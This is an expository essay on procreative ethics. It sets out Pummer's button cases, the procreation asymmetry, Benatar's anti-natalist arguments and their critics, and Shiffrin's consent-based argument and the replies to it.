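# Creating beings whose good lives include pain, and the procreation asymmetry

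## What does it mean to create a good life that includes pain?

Procreative ethics is the study of when it is permissible, obligatory or wrong to create new beings. Nearly every life people consider good includes some illness, grief or pain, so anyone who creates such a life also creates the suffering in it. Philosophers disagree about whether that suffering counts against creating the life, and about whether the good in that life can make up for it.

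In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, the philosopher Theron Pummer (2024) uses three imaginary cases to make the disagreement precise. In each, someone can press a button that creates a person, without harming or benefiting anyone else. Eve would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, Amy would have 60 years of happiness and 6 months of suffering, and Zeke would have 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Nearly everyone thinks it permissible to create Eve and wrong to create Zeke. The dispute is over Amy, whose life is the most like a real person's.

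The years are a convenient unit. "Happiness" in these cases stands for whatever makes a life go well for the one who lives it, such as pleasure, achievement or friendship, and "suffering" stands for whatever makes it go badly. A life with more happiness than suffering is a *net-positive life*, or a life worth living, and one with more suffering than happiness is a *net-negative life*, or a miserable life. Zeke's life is an extreme example of a net-negative life, but Pummer also describes Zara, who would have 6 months of suffering and 1 month of happiness. Zara suffers exactly as much as Amy does, but her life is net-negative while Amy's is net-positive, because Amy has more happiness.

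If a legislature permanently banned the creation of suffering minds, the ban's effect would depend on what "suffering mind" meant. If it meant any mind that ever suffers, a definition that also covers almost every child ever born, the ban would forbid creating Amy. If it meant only minds whose suffering outweighs everything good in their lives, the ban would allow creating Amy but not Zara or Zeke. The cases of Eve and Zeke don't help choose between these definitions, because both allow creating Eve and forbid creating Zeke. If the drafters left the term vague, the first court to hear a case like Amy's would have to choose a definition, and if nobody could amend the ban, a mistaken choice would stay in place.

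### Worth starting and worth continuing

The phrase "a life worth living" can mean a life worth starting or a life worth continuing, and the two may have different thresholds. David Benatar, the best-known defender of anti-natalism (the view that it is wrong to bring new sentient beings, or at least new people, into existence), thinks they do. *In Defence of Genethical Parity* (Bayne, 2010) quotes his observation that most people do not think a missing limb makes a life worth ending, yet most of the same people think it better not to create somebody who will lack a limb. He thinks ending a life needs a stronger justification than not starting one. According to Cox's *The Goodness of Existence*, his reason is that people who already exist have an interest in continuing to exist, whereas nobody has an interest in coming into existence.

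Bayne argues that the same threshold applies to starting a life and to continuing one. His main objection to a higher threshold for starting a life is that its defenders have trouble saying where it is. Purdy would prevent births where there is a significant risk of a worse than normal life, which might rule out a large share of the world's children. Harris describes a strong obligation to avoid creating people who will have disease or injury, but most people eventually have some disease or injury. Benatar gives a definite answer, that no life containing any pain is worth starting, but few others are willing to accept this. Bayne's own threshold is the one people already use when they think about suicide or euthanasia, which is roughly that a life is worth starting or continuing if its goods will defeat its harms.

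Bayne suspects that the intuition about the missing limb is weaker than it looks. He asks whether it would be wrong to create a person without a limb in a world where everybody lacked one. He also thinks people may be confusing the judgment that this child's life is not worth starting with the judgment that the parents should have had a different, better-off child. That seems a fair explanation of the disability cases. It explains less about Amy's case, because her button creates either Amy or nobody, so a person who hesitates to press it cannot be thinking of a happier child.

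Hardly anyone doubts that Amy, once alive, would have good reason to go on living. In *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, Leak (2026) describes it as still unresolved whether Benatar is entitled to agree. Leak examines the two theories Benatar relies on: that death deprives a person of the good things in life, and that it annihilates the person.

### The procreation asymmetry

How good an outcome is and whether an act is permitted are separate questions. Pummer compares a future of one billion people, each at a welfare level of 100, with a future of two billion different people, each at 200. Many would call the larger, happier future better, but it does not follow that anyone must bring it about. A total utilitarian would say it does follow, because they think people must always maximize total welfare. Pummer thinks an adult must save a drowning child because of what could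 be said, from the child's own point of view, against letting the child die, not because the world would be better with the child in it.

The *procreation asymmetry* is the claim that we have a moral reason not to create a being whose life would be miserable, but no duty to create one just because its life would be happy. It implies that there is a moral reason not to press Zeke's button, but no duty to press Eve's.

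The idea goes back to Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*. Narveson was answering a common objection, that utilitarianism requires people to have as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness would exceed their misery. He replied that a utilitarian duty arises only when an act would make some particular person more or less happy. He imagined a king who promises the people of Fervia a great increase in their general happiness, then annexes a city of extremely happy Martians. The average goes up, but no particular Fervian is happier. A happy baby raises the average in the same way. The baby is not *happier* as a result of being born, since there is nothing to compare its happiness with. Effects on the parents or the public can still give people reasons to have children, but Narveson set those aside as a separate question, much as Pummer's button example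 also does.

Misery differs from happiness here because people break a duty only when there is someone they have failed. A couple who have no child have not broken a duty to make their child happy, because there is no child they have failed. But a couple who knowingly have a child with a painful lifelong disease do break a duty to prevent suffering, because the child now suffers and they could have prevented it.

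McMahan (1981) named this view "the Asymmetry" in *Problems of Population Theory*, a review of a book of essays on future generations. As he stated it, there is a strong moral reason not to conceive someone whose life would be worse than no life at all, but no reason, or only a relatively weak one, to conceive someone because their life would be worth living. Twenty-seven years later, McMahan still found the asymmetry intuitively compelling and extraordinarily difficult to defend.

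The discussion so far concerns reasons for acting. Some philosophers state the asymmetry as a claim about the value of outcomes, that adding a miserable life makes an outcome worse but adding a happy life does not make it better. The claim about reasons does not depend on that claim. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, whom Narveson quotes, preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings. Narveson answered that this was a matter of taste, like a preference for large families. But someone could agree with Smart that the larger universe is better and still deny that it is wrong to leave the second million uncreated. Pummer defends the asymmetry as a claim about what people must do and takes no position on the value of outcomes.

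If the asymmetry applies only to whole lives, then Amy clearly belongs with Eve, because her life is worth living. McMahan's later statement of the asymmetry supports this, since it includes the claim that there is no general moral reason *not* to create someone whose life would be worth living.

The difficulty starts when someone applies the same thought to the parts of a life. Pummer grants that Amy would have no overall complaint about being created, but he thinks she would still have a *pro tanto complaint*, which is something that counts against an act from an individual's point of view even if that individual has no overall complaint. Her 6 months of suffering would be a reason against pressing the button. If happiness never requires anyone to create a life, her 60 years of happiness would do nothing to require pressing it. That leaves only a reason against creating Amy, so creating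 her seems wrong, and it would seem just as wrong if she suffered for only an afternoon. Pummer calls this conclusion "Same-Life Antinatalism" and finds it deeply implausible. He avoids it by saying that happiness can make creating a life permissible without making it obligatory.

Narveson's reasoning can be extended in the same way. His examples were of children who would be miserable, but he appealed to a duty to prevent suffering, and Amy's creator could also have prevented her 6 months of suffering. So premises that seemed designed only for Zeke's case can also lead to a ban on creating Amy.

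### Comparing a life with no life at all

In everyday cases, to harm people is to leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Zeke looks like the clearest victim imaginable, but it is hard to say what he is worse off *than*. Feinberg (1986), in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, took up this puzzle in connection with "wrongful life" suits, in which a severely impaired child seeks damages for having been born. Feinberg's own test for harm was counterfactual: it compares the state of a person's interests with the state they would have been in if someone had acted differently. Cox credits him with an argument that, applied to Zeke, goes like this:

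1. To harm Zeke, an act must make him worse off.
2. "Worse off" relates two states of one and the same being.
3. So if coming into existence harms Zeke, there must be some other state in which he is better off.
4. Never existing is not a state that Zeke, or anybody, can be in.
5. So coming into existence cannot make Zeke worse off, and cannot harm him.

Feinberg did not accept this implication. In his notes, he describes a child as severely harmed by being born into a life not worth living. He also argues that a judge overstated the point in calling it impossible to choose between nonexistence and life as an illegitimate child, since he considered such a life clearly preferable.

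According to Bayne, David Heyd holds that coming into existence can be neither a harm nor a benefit, so it is as meaningless for unhappy people to resent their parents for having had them as it is for happy people to be grateful. Bayne replies that this leads to an unwelcome view of death. If creation cannot harm anyone because there is no second state to compare with existence, then it seems that death cannot harm anyone either, since the dead are not in a state of being worse off. Heyd responds that death happens to an identifiable person, while nobody is waiting to be conceived. Bayne grants this, but notes that once Zeke exists, there is an identifiable person in his case too. Zeke can wish that he had never lived, and because an actual man has this wish, it does not require a nonexistent Zeke to have wishes.

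McMahan also saw the problem about death, and tried comparing alternatives instead of states. Death can then be a worse alternative for someone than living on. But this comparison produces a paradox when applied to conception. If a couple never have a child, this is not worse for the child, so it seems that having the child would not have been better for him. Yet if they do have him and his life goes well, he can apparently say that never existing would have been worse for him.

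The reply McMahan found more straightforward was to give up the demand for a comparison. A life can be good or bad for the person who lives it because of what it contains, whether or not the alternative would have been better or worse for that person. In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, McMahan (2012) explains that causing people to exist is good for them when the good elements of their lives more than compensate for the bad ones, and bad for them when they do not. He calls these *existential* benefits and harms. Comparison still applies when the same person would exist under more than one option. If someone can create a person who will live happily to 80, the same person living only to 60, or nobody, the longer life is better for that person than the shorter one, but neither is better for that person than never existing.

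Philosophers who agree with McMahan on this much still differ over what value nonexistence has. In 1981 he thought it reasonable to set that value at zero, as a starting point for the calculation. Bykvist, in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, agrees that creating people can benefit or harm them without leaving them better or worse off, but denies that nonexistence has even neutral value for anyone. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Better to Be than Not to Be?*, argue instead that existing can be better or worse for a person than not existing. They say this need not imply the absurd claim that nonexistence would have been worse or better for someone who never existed. Their argument relies on a fitting-attitudes analysis of value, on which, roughly, one thing is better for a person than another if it is fitting to prefer it for that person's sake.

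It hardly matters in Zeke's case which of these replies is right, because each allows us to say that his life is bad for him and that this is why nobody should press the button.

Amy's case is harder because her life contains a harm but is a benefit overall. McMahan points out that people use "benefit" both for each good in a life and for their sum. For example, someone who receives $10 a day for a year has received 365 benefits and also one benefit of $3,650. "Harm" works in much the same way. Amy's creator harms her if "harm" refers to the 6 months of suffering, but benefits her if "benefit" refers to the balance of her whole life. Bayne's threshold depends on that balance. Benatar thinks the 6 months alone are enough to make Amy's life not worth starting, and he would think the same if her only suffering were a pinprick.

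## Does any pain at all make coming into existence a harm?

Benatar's answer is yes, and philosophers call his main argument for it the asymmetry argument. It first reached a wide audience in his 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), defended it against a group of critics. It starts from four claims:

1. Pain is bad.
2. Pleasure is good.
3. When there is no pain, that is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy it.
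4. When there is no pleasure, that is bad only if somebody exists who misses out on it.

"Pain" and "pleasure" here stand for harms and benefits of every kind. Applied to Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and 6 months of suffering, the four claims fill a two-by-two table:

| | Amy exists | Amy never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad (1) | Absent: good (3) |
| Pleasure | Present: good (2) | Absent: not bad (4) |

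Benatar compares the two cells in each row of the table. In the top row, no pain is better than pain, so never existing has an advantage. In the bottom row, Amy's happiness would be good for her, but if she never existed nobody would miss it, so its absence is no worse than its presence and existing has no advantage. Since never existing is better in one respect and worse in none, Benatar concludes that it is better for Amy overall, and that coming into existence harms her.

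This reasoning doesn't depend on the amounts in the cells. Doubling Amy's happiness changes nothing, because the bottom row never gives existence an advantage. If her suffering shrinks to a single pinprick, the top row still favors never existing. The critic David Boonin imagines a Lucky Child with a million units of pleasure and only 100 units of pain. Benatar answers that this child may be lucky compared with other children, but is not lucky enough if somebody actually creates him. Only a life with no pain, like Eve's, would escape the argument. *A Dilemma for Benatar's Asymmetry Argument* (Yoshizawa 2021) therefore describes the conclusion as the claim that existence is always a harm in reality, though not necessarily.

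Claim 3 puzzles many readers, because it is hard to see how the absence of pain can be good for Amy if she never exists. McMahan thinks the claim makes sense only if it means that the world is better, not that anything is better for a person. Benatar rejects this reading. He compares the two situations by the interests of the person who exists in one of them, and by "good" he means only that the absence of pain is better than the pain would have been. He says the absence is neutral in itself. Piller (2022), in *Benatar's Anti-Natalism*, compares this with telling someone who fell off a roof that it is good they only broke a leg. A broken leg is bad, but it is better than what usually happens.

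### Why accept the asymmetry?

Benatar suspects that most people accept his four claims until they see where the claims lead. Since he expected them to back out at that point, he also argued that the claims explain four common judgments:

- The procreation asymmetry, which Benatar states in terms of duties: we have a duty not to create miserable people, but no duty to create happy ones.
- It is strange to give, as a reason for having a child, that the child will benefit. It is not strange to give, as a reason against having one, that the child will suffer.
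- People who have created a suffering child can regret it for that child's sake. People who failed to create a happy child cannot regret that for the child's sake.
- We are rightly sad about people suffering in distant places, but we need not be sad about the happy people who are missing from an uninhabited island or planet.

He explains each case the same way. Suffering is bad and its absence is better, so there is something to prevent, regret or be sad about. Happiness is good, but when nobody exists to miss it, its absence isn't bad, so there is nothing to regret. He imagines creatures called "shmersons", who would get a lot of pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. No shmersons exist, and it would be bizarre to think things are worse because that pleasure is missing.

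Yoshizawa (2022), in *Reconstructing David Benatar's Asymmetry Argument*, finds that the only positive support Benatar offers for the asymmetry is that it explains these judgments, and that the rest of his case serves to show that the asymmetry is consistent. If the judgments are mistaken, or if something else explains them better, the asymmetry has little support left.

David Spurrett doubts that the judgments are as common as Benatar supposes, because many religious people and some nationalists believe they have a duty to reproduce. Benatar replies that these people want children for the sake of God or the nation, and that his claim concerns duties owed to the children themselves. That seems right, but his reply about reasons before birth is less convincing. Spurrett notes that people do say they want a child for the child's own sake, and Benatar answers that people also address the dead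 in eulogies, which is strange too. But if a good life can be good for the person who lives it, as McMahan's idea of existential benefits implies, then it makes sense for parents to say they hope to give someone a good life.

### The person who recovers quickly

A natural response to the table is to add up the good and bad in each option. If each month of happiness counts as +1 and each month of suffering as −1, Amy's life scores 720 − 6 = 714. Never existing might score +6 for the suffering it avoids and 0 for the missing happiness, which is neither good nor bad, so existing scores higher. Thaddeus Metz argues more generally that even if Benatar's four claims are true, we need to know how much good and bad there is before we can say which option is better.

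Benatar replies that the zero misrepresents claim 4. Scoring Amy's happiness as a plus and its absence as zero already treats her happiness as an advantage over never existing, which is what he denies. He offers an analogy with two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick is prone to illness but has the capacity to recover quickly. Healthy lacks that capacity but never falls ill. Quick recovery is good for Sick, but it gives him no advantage over Healthy, who never needs it. Scoring it as a plus for Sick and a zero for Healthy would wrongly count it as an advantage.

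Skott Brill objects that quick recovery is valuable only as a means to health, whereas happiness is valuable in itself. Quick recovery also can't leave Sick better off than someone who was never ill, since all it can do is shorten an illness. Amy's happiness, by contrast, does far more than cancel her suffering.

Benatar answers that he needed an example of a good whose absence deprives nobody. The lack of something good in itself always deprives people who already exist, so he had to use a good that is valuable only as a means. He also says that the comparison with Sick and Healthy can serve merely as an illustration, since he thinks he has already established the asymmetry. This protects the argument from Brill's objection, but then the comparison won't persuade anyone who doubts that Amy's missing happiness is like Healthy's missing capacity.

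### Treating absent pain and absent pleasure alike

Many critics would rather change the table. One way is to count absent pleasure as bad. Benatar judges the absence of Amy's pain by the interests she would have had, and these would have included happiness as well as avoiding pain. Piller argues that, by that standard, never existing has a disadvantage because it leaves out the pleasures of life, so claim 4 is false.

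Benatar accepts that we could call absent pleasure bad without being illogical, but he thinks we should not, because we would then have to give up some of the four judgments. We would have a reason to create happy people for their own sake, and a reason to be sad about the happy people missing from uninhabited planets. Boonin tries to avoid part of this problem by adding that making things worse is wrong only when it is worse for someone who actually exists at some time. Benatar grants that this explains our duties, but he thinks Boonin's view contradicts the other three judgments, which are about reasons, regret and sadness.

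Metz suggests another change to the table, which is to rate absent pain as merely not bad. If Metz means that the absence of pain is neutral in itself, Benatar agrees. But Benatar's claim is that the absence of pain is better than its presence, which is hard to deny. He adds that if we rate absent pain and absent pleasure the same way, the ratings can't explain why we treat misery and happiness so differently.

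Ben Bradley argues that the table is inconsistent. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, gives one version of Bradley's objection. If calling pleasure good means that it is better than its absence, then its absence is worse, and therefore bad, which contradicts claim 4. Benatar replies that the relevant comparison is with an absence that deprives somebody, and he has never denied that this kind of absence is bad.

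So the symmetrical views are coherent, but they require giving up some common judgments, such as that empty planets are nothing to regret. Whether to accept them depends on which beliefs we hold most firmly. Someone who is surer that Amy's parents did her no harm can reasonably give up the belief about planets. Benatar would say this begs the question, because whether ordinary lives are harmful is what is in dispute. But he relies on common judgments himself, and it is hard to see why the four he chose should count while the judgment about Amy does not.

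### From parts of a life to a whole life

Yoshizawa grants the four judgments and all four of Benatar's claims, but objects that they are about different things. The judgments are about whole lives, for example whether to create a miserable person or a happy one, while Benatar's table is about parts of lives, such as pains and pleasures. Most lives contain both pains and pleasures, so Benatar has to move from the parts to the whole at some point, and the result depends on when he does it.

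Benatar reaches his conclusion by comparing the parts of a life first. On his view, each of Amy's pains is worse than its absence, and none of her pleasures is better than its absence, so her life as a whole is a harm. But this makes every happy life with some pain in it a harm, which the common judgments don't imply. Most people think they have no duty to create happy children, which is very different from thinking they have a duty *not* to. Most people also feel nothing about the happy people missing from an empty island, though relief would be more appropriate if Benatar were right.

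Now suppose he evaluates the whole life first. Zeke's life is miserable, so its presence is bad and its absence is good. Amy's life is happy, so its presence is good and its absence is not bad. All four judgments follow easily. We have a duty not to create Zeke and no duty to create Amy, and we could regret creating him but not failing to create her. But Amy's 6 months of suffering no longer make her life a harm, because we have already weighed them against her happiness. The common judgments therefore support a version of the asymmetry that doesn't lead to anti-natalism.

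Benatar suggested in reply to Yoshizawa that ordinary people think imprecisely about procreation, so an explanation of their judgments may be good even if it has a gap. Yoshizawa answers that this would be fair if there were no better explanation, but that the version about whole lives explains the judgments at least as well and has no gap.

Benatar could also repeat his objection to Bayne's proposal, which explains the judgments by an asymmetry between good and bad lives. He objected that the proposal only restates the duty it is meant to explain. Yoshizawa finds this uncharitable, because Bayne was using a claim about value to explain a claim about duty. The version about whole lives also uses only Benatar's own four claims. Benatar says they cover harms and benefits of every kind, so it is hard for him to object to applying them to a life.

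A defender might correctly point out that "we have no duty to create happy people" is still true if we have a duty not to create them. But the defender would also have to tell people that they should be pleased about empty islands. It would be odd to support a theory with people's attitudes and then tell them those attitudes are wrong.

Yoshizawa's *David Benatarʼs Argument from Asymmetry* defends the argument as basically correct but criticizes Benatar's attempt to support it as the best explanation of our moral intuitions. Yoshizawa returned to the subject in a 2025 paper, *The Wrong Inference to the Best Explanation for Anti-Natalism*.

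### Changing the standard between rows

Piller thinks that each of the four claims can be true on some reading, but that no single standard makes the whole argument work. If Amy exists, then by the standard of her interests, her suffering is worse than no suffering and her happiness is better than no happiness. If she never exists, nothing is better or worse for her, so her missing happiness is no loss to her and her missing pain is no gain. Benatar judges pain as if Amy existed (the top row) and pleasure as if she did not (the bottom row).

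Piller then does the reverse, judging pleasure as if the person existed and pain as if they did not. Existence would then have an advantage in pleasure and no disadvantage in pain, so any life with any pleasure would be a benefit. If Zeke had one pleasant afternoon in 60 years of suffering, we would have to say that he was lucky to be born. That is absurd, and Piller thinks Benatar's argument makes the same mistake in the other direction.

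Benatar denies that the standard changes when Amy doesn't exist, because he thinks we can always use the interests she would have had. Piller replies that if his house burned down, this would be bad for him, his wife and their two children, but not for a third child they never had. Benatar's method seems to imply that it would be bad for that child, who would also have loved the house.

Benatar might also reply as he did to Metz, that once we accept the asymmetry, it makes no sense to judge the missing pleasures of someone who never exists by the standards we use for existing people. This is consistent, but it only repeats that pleasure and pain need different treatment. To justify this difference, he has to go back to the four judgments, and then Yoshizawa's objection applies again.

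Draper accepts more of Benatar's argument than Piller does. She agrees that never existing is better for Amy in one way, that existing is not better for Amy in any way, and that pleasure and pain are asymmetrical. She explains the asymmetry by saying that pain is bad unconditionally, whereas a person's pleasure has value only if that person exists at some time. Yet she denies that it would be better for Amy never to exist.

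Draper's reason is that the standards for ranking the two options depend on which of them comes about. If Amy exists, her pleasure has value, and existing is much better for her. If she never exists, her pleasure has no value but her pain would still have been bad, so never existing is better. Benatar's conclusion follows if we use only the standards that apply in both cases, because those leave out her pleasure. Draper thinks we should apply each set of standards in full and draw a conclusion only if they agree. For Amy they disagree, so the two options can't be ranked, even as equally good.

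Draper's method gives sensible results for the other characters too. Zeke has no happiness, so his never existing is better by both sets of standards. The same is true of Zara, who has 6 months of suffering and 1 month of happiness, because her suffering outweighs her happiness even when both count. The method therefore draws the line between net-positive and net-negative lives, where most people would draw it.

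The weak point is Draper's reason for preferring her method, which is the common-sense judgment that if the good in someone's life far exceeds the bad, it would not be better for them never to have existed. Benatar rejects that judgment, so he can reject her method, but many people will find the judgment hard to give up. *Against Anti-natalism* describes a girl at a playground who scratches her knee, cries, and is soon back on her feet with a grin. It takes a strong argument to show that she would have been better off never existing, and Benatar's argument presupposes his method rather than Draper's.

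### How bad is an ordinary life?

Benatar also has a quite different argument, which doesn't depend on comparing existence with never existing. His quality-of-life argument aims to show that even the best human lives are much worse than people think. It has three steps:

1. People's opinions of their own lives are unreliable. They tend to be optimistic, they adapt to misfortune, and they judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so they overlook the harms that everyone suffers.
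2. Those opinions leave out a great many bad things. Leak lists some of Benatar's examples, which range from hunger, itches and tiredness to grief, depression and disease. Benatar also observes that there is chronic pain but no chronic pleasure.
3. Even if the first two steps fail, anyone who has a child exposes that child to a risk of terrible suffering. Benatar compares this to Russian roulette with the gun pointed at somebody else.

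Brooke Alan Trisel questions the evidence that people are biased toward optimism, since much of it comes from American undergraduates and some research suggests that the bias is weaker outside the West. Benatar replies that other studies have found the bias in children, mill workers and people in many countries, and that the studies casting doubt on it measured only people's expectations about the future. Trisel also notes that 78% of primary care patients in one World Health Organization study had no persistent pain in the previous year. Benatar says that the remaining 22% sounds like a lot, and he is surely right that the chance of persistent pain over a whole lifetime is much higher.

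Saul Smilansky finds it significant that most people say they are happy, and that they say so more often in countries where life is better. Benatar replies that people can know whether they are feeling pleasure now and still be wrong about how well their lives are going. If people everywhere overestimate, those in better conditions will still report more happiness. Both points are fair, but they show only that the reports could be too high, not by how much. If Amy thinks her life has 62 years of happiness when it has 60, she is mistaken, but her life is still very good.

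Benatar relies partly on a demanding standard to show that the truth is much worse. Trisel thinks we should judge lives by what the laws of nature allow. Benatar would judge them against perfection, which he compares to marking a student's essay out of 100. That scale doesn't set a pass mark, so he can say that only a perfect life is worth starting, while a much less than perfect one may be worth continuing. But a life that falls far short of 100 may still contain much more good than bad. To set the mark for starting a life at 100, Benatar needs a reason to think that any shortfall makes existence a harm, and that reason comes from the asymmetry argument.

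The quality-of-life argument also creates a difficulty about death. The asymmetry argument alone doesn't imply that existing people would be better off dead, because death deprives them of future goods. Leak replies that we have to ask whether death deprives them of anything *overall*. Someone who had one nice meal a week and spent the rest of the time walking on hot coals would lose the meals by dying, but would not be worse off on balance. If ordinary lives are as bad as Benatar says, nearly everyone's future holds more bad than good, and death would usually spare people more than it took from them.

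Benatar has two ways to resist this. First, he says that thinking well of one's life can improve it, perhaps enough to make it worth continuing. Leak agrees that this could help someone whose life is just below that threshold, but Benatar describes most lives as far worse. Second, Benatar thinks death is bad because it annihilates the person, apart from anything it deprives them of. Leak tests this with Frances Kamm's Limbo Man, who would like to put off his end by spending time in a coma, even though he would gain no extra good experiences. That may show that people dislike annihilation for its own sake. But Limbo Man would be wiser to skip the coma if doing so would make his life slightly better, so annihilation doesn't seem to make death much worse.

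Leak concludes that if Benatar is right about birth, death is good for most people, if not everyone. This makes Benatar's pessimism harder to accept, since he can hold that death is a serious loss for most people only by admitting that their lives have much more to offer than he says. It doesn't refute his view of birth, because he might be wrong only about death.

### From a harm to a wrong

Even if coming into existence is always a harm, it doesn't follow that creating people is always wrong. Benatar points out that locking up murderers may harm them without being wrong. According to Yoshizawa, Benatar also accepts that other people's interests can outweigh a minor harm to the person created. So if a couple badly wanted a child whose only suffering would be a pinprick, Benatar could consistently say that having the child would harm it but not be wrong. A ban on creating any mind that suffers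 would forbid this, but his asymmetry argument alone gives no reason for such a ban.

Benatar agrees that the asymmetry argument is not enough for anti-natalism. He says it shows that never existing is better, but not how great a harm existence is, so he adds a second argument about the quality of life. Some critics infer that his case depends entirely on this second argument. They reason that if ordinary lives are bad enough to make procreation wrong, it is wrong whether or not the asymmetry holds, and that if they aren't, the asymmetry shows only a harm that may be too small to matter.

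Even a very pessimistic view of life implies nothing about what anyone should do without a moral premise. In *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility*, Sauchelli (2025) starts from the premise that human existence is bad overall for humans because of a form of evil it causes. He argues that humans therefore have a collective duty to stop procreating, provided that stopping does not create more of the same evil.

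Benatar's Russian roulette comparison is less pessimistic, since it requires only that some lives go terribly and that nobody can be sure in advance which ones. Smilansky answers that people take serious physical and emotional risks all the time, so the riskiness of life doesn't prove much. Benatar replies that those people choose their risks, whereas parents impose the risks of life on a child who has no say.

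## Is it wrong to impose pain on someone who could not consent?

In a 1999 paper, *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin gave the best-known argument that imposing pain on someone who could not consent can be wrong. She doesn't rely on Benatar's claim that any pain makes existence a harm overall. She starts with a story about a rich man, Wealthy, who wants to share his money with the people of a nearby island, who are already comfortably off. Wealthy can't land or contact them, so he flies over and drops a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million, taking care not to hit anyone. Most of the islanders are delighted, but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky.

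In *The Risk of a Lifetime*, Weinberg (2016) quotes the story with a detail that makes it more like procreation. If the cube had missed Unlucky, it would have landed at someone else's feet. So he could not have had the gold without the broken arm, much as a child cannot have a life without the suffering in it.

Unlucky may well be better off overall, but Shiffrin still thinks Wealthy had no right to expose him to the risk, even though Wealthy could reasonably have taken the same risk himself by standing under the falling gold.

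### Preventing harm and giving benefits

Shiffrin thinks we may sometimes hurt people without their consent. A rescuer may break a drowning man's arm while pulling him out of the water, because the injury prevents a greater harm. The gold, by contrast, is what she calls a pure benefit, something good whose absence is not a harm. *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism* (Singh, 2018) lists some of her other examples, including an exceptional memory and 20 extra IQ points. It seems wrong to break someone's arm without their permission in order to give them either of these, even if they end up better off overall.

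Shiffrin's explanation depends on her account of harm, which counts bad conditions such as pain, disability and broken limbs as harms whether or not the person would otherwise have been better off. These conditions make people endure their lives instead of directing them, which opens a gap between what happens to them and what they want. Choosing to suffer for a goal closes part of that gap, but a reward that comes without their agreement does not.

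Procreation seems more like the gold case than like a rescue, because nobody is in danger before being conceived. Amy's creator would give her happiness she would never have missed, along with suffering she never agreed to. Shiffrin can object to how Amy got her life while agreeing that it is good overall. The objection does not imply that Amy would be better off never existing.

Shiffrin also doesn't conclude that creating Amy is wrong. She calls acts of this kind "morally problematic but not always impermissible", and says it is wrong to have a child without a commitment to share or relieve the child's burdens. Singh doubts that this commitment is enough, because offering compensation doesn't make a harmful act permissible. Wealthy couldn't gain a right to break arms by hiring a doctor in advance. Good parents do more than compensate, since comforting a sick child makes the illness less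 bad while it lasts. But some of the suffering will remain, and Shiffrin still has to explain why parents may impose it.

Without the commitment to help, her reasoning leads to a stricter principle. In Singh's formulation, we may knowingly do non-trivial harm to people without their consent only to save them from a greater harm. This would forbid creating Amy but allow a life whose only suffering was Benatar's pinprick, because that harm is trivial. Singh nevertheless does not endorse anti-natalism, and suggests that a value other than welfare, such as dignity, might justify procreation.

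### Can anyone wrong a person who doesn't exist yet?

Weinberg reads Shiffrin's argument as a complaint that belongs to the actual child, Amy, who has to live a life she never agreed to, even though there was nobody to ask before her creation. The complaint may seem absurd for that reason, and Jensen, in a review of *The Risk of a Lifetime*, wonders why Weinberg doesn't dismiss the argument on this ground.

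Pruss (2026), in *Antinatalism and proxy consent*, gives an example of how someone can have a complaint about an act that took place before they existed. Suppose someone builds a robot that lies dormant for 25 years, then picks a random 20-year-old and forcibly performs cosmetic surgery on them. The builder has violated the victim's autonomy, even though the victim wasn't born when the builder acted. Amy's case differs because the victim could have had a life without the surgery, while Amy could have had a life only if the button was pressed. That may weaken Amy's complaint, but she can still have one even though she didn't exist when her creator acted.

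Pruss defends procreation, and he thinks parents can also consent on behalf of children who don't exist yet. For example, a couple who expect to have more children could sign a form today allowing doctors to amputate a future child's leg if it became gangrenous. This answers people who say that proxy consent is impossible before birth, but it doesn't answer Shiffrin. She counts death as a harm, so she can also allow an amputation that saves the child's life. Answering her requires a case in which parents may let a child suffer for a pure benefit.

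Weinberg points out that parents teach their children to ride bicycles and ice skate, knowing that they will fall, and we don't think the parents need the children's consent. She argues that children have no consent rights to violate, because they aren't yet competent to exercise them. Parents have the authority to decide for their children, but Wealthy had no such authority over the islanders, who were competent adults.

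A natural objection is that children grow up, and the adults they become have to live with the decision. Weinberg replies that guardians should postpone only the decisions that can wait. We shouldn't sell a friend's car while she is under anesthetic, because she can decide when she wakes up. But nobody can postpone the decision to have a child until the child is old enough to make it. Pruss adds that if the problem were the effect on the future adult, a couple who ought not to have children could become free to have one by learning that it would die painlessly at the age of four, which would be absurd.

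Singh thinks this reply gives too little weight to how serious the harm is. Even if people have no consent rights, we need a good enough reason to hurt them. Weinberg would probably agree, since she says a 13-year-old shouldn't climb Mount Everest. Parental authority also exists to serve a child's interests, and on Weinberg's own view nobody has an interest in being created. So the reply may show that Amy's creator doesn't violate her right to consent, but it doesn't give a reason to create her.

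Weinberg's reply also depends on people starting life as babies. She admits that Shiffrin's argument would be much stronger if we created competent adults, who would have consent rights from the start. So her reply applies to Pummer's case only if the button creates Amy as an infant.

### Would Amy have agreed?

Most parents would probably say their children would have agreed to be born, if anyone could have asked them. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. Shiffrin accepts it when the aim is to prevent a greater harm, as when a rescuer assumes a drowning man would rather have a broken arm than die. When the aim is a pure benefit, she thinks we should presume people would refuse unless we have evidence otherwise.

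Singh distinguishes two ways to work out what people would agree to. One is to ask what a particular person would accept, given their own aims. If Wealthy knew the islanders very well, he might be able to say that they would gladly take the risk. Parents know something about the circumstances their child will be born into, but they can't know what the child will want, since siblings raised in the same home can want very different things. The other way is to ask what any reasonable person would accept. We do this when we make children go to school or make it harder for smokers to buy cigarettes. But Singh thinks these measures prevent harms, such as illness and the effects of a poor education, so they don't help to justify procreation.

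There are exceptions when the harm is small. Singh imagines a tour guide on a train who sees a magnificent sunset while all the passengers are asleep. He wakes them by pressing a button that sends a mild electric shock through their seats. That seems acceptable, even though the shock doesn't spare them any harm, since missing a sunset isn't one. If the shock might burn or scar them, it no longer seems acceptable. Singh compares procreation to the stronger shock, because the harms of life are serious and long-lasting, and people can escape them only by dying.

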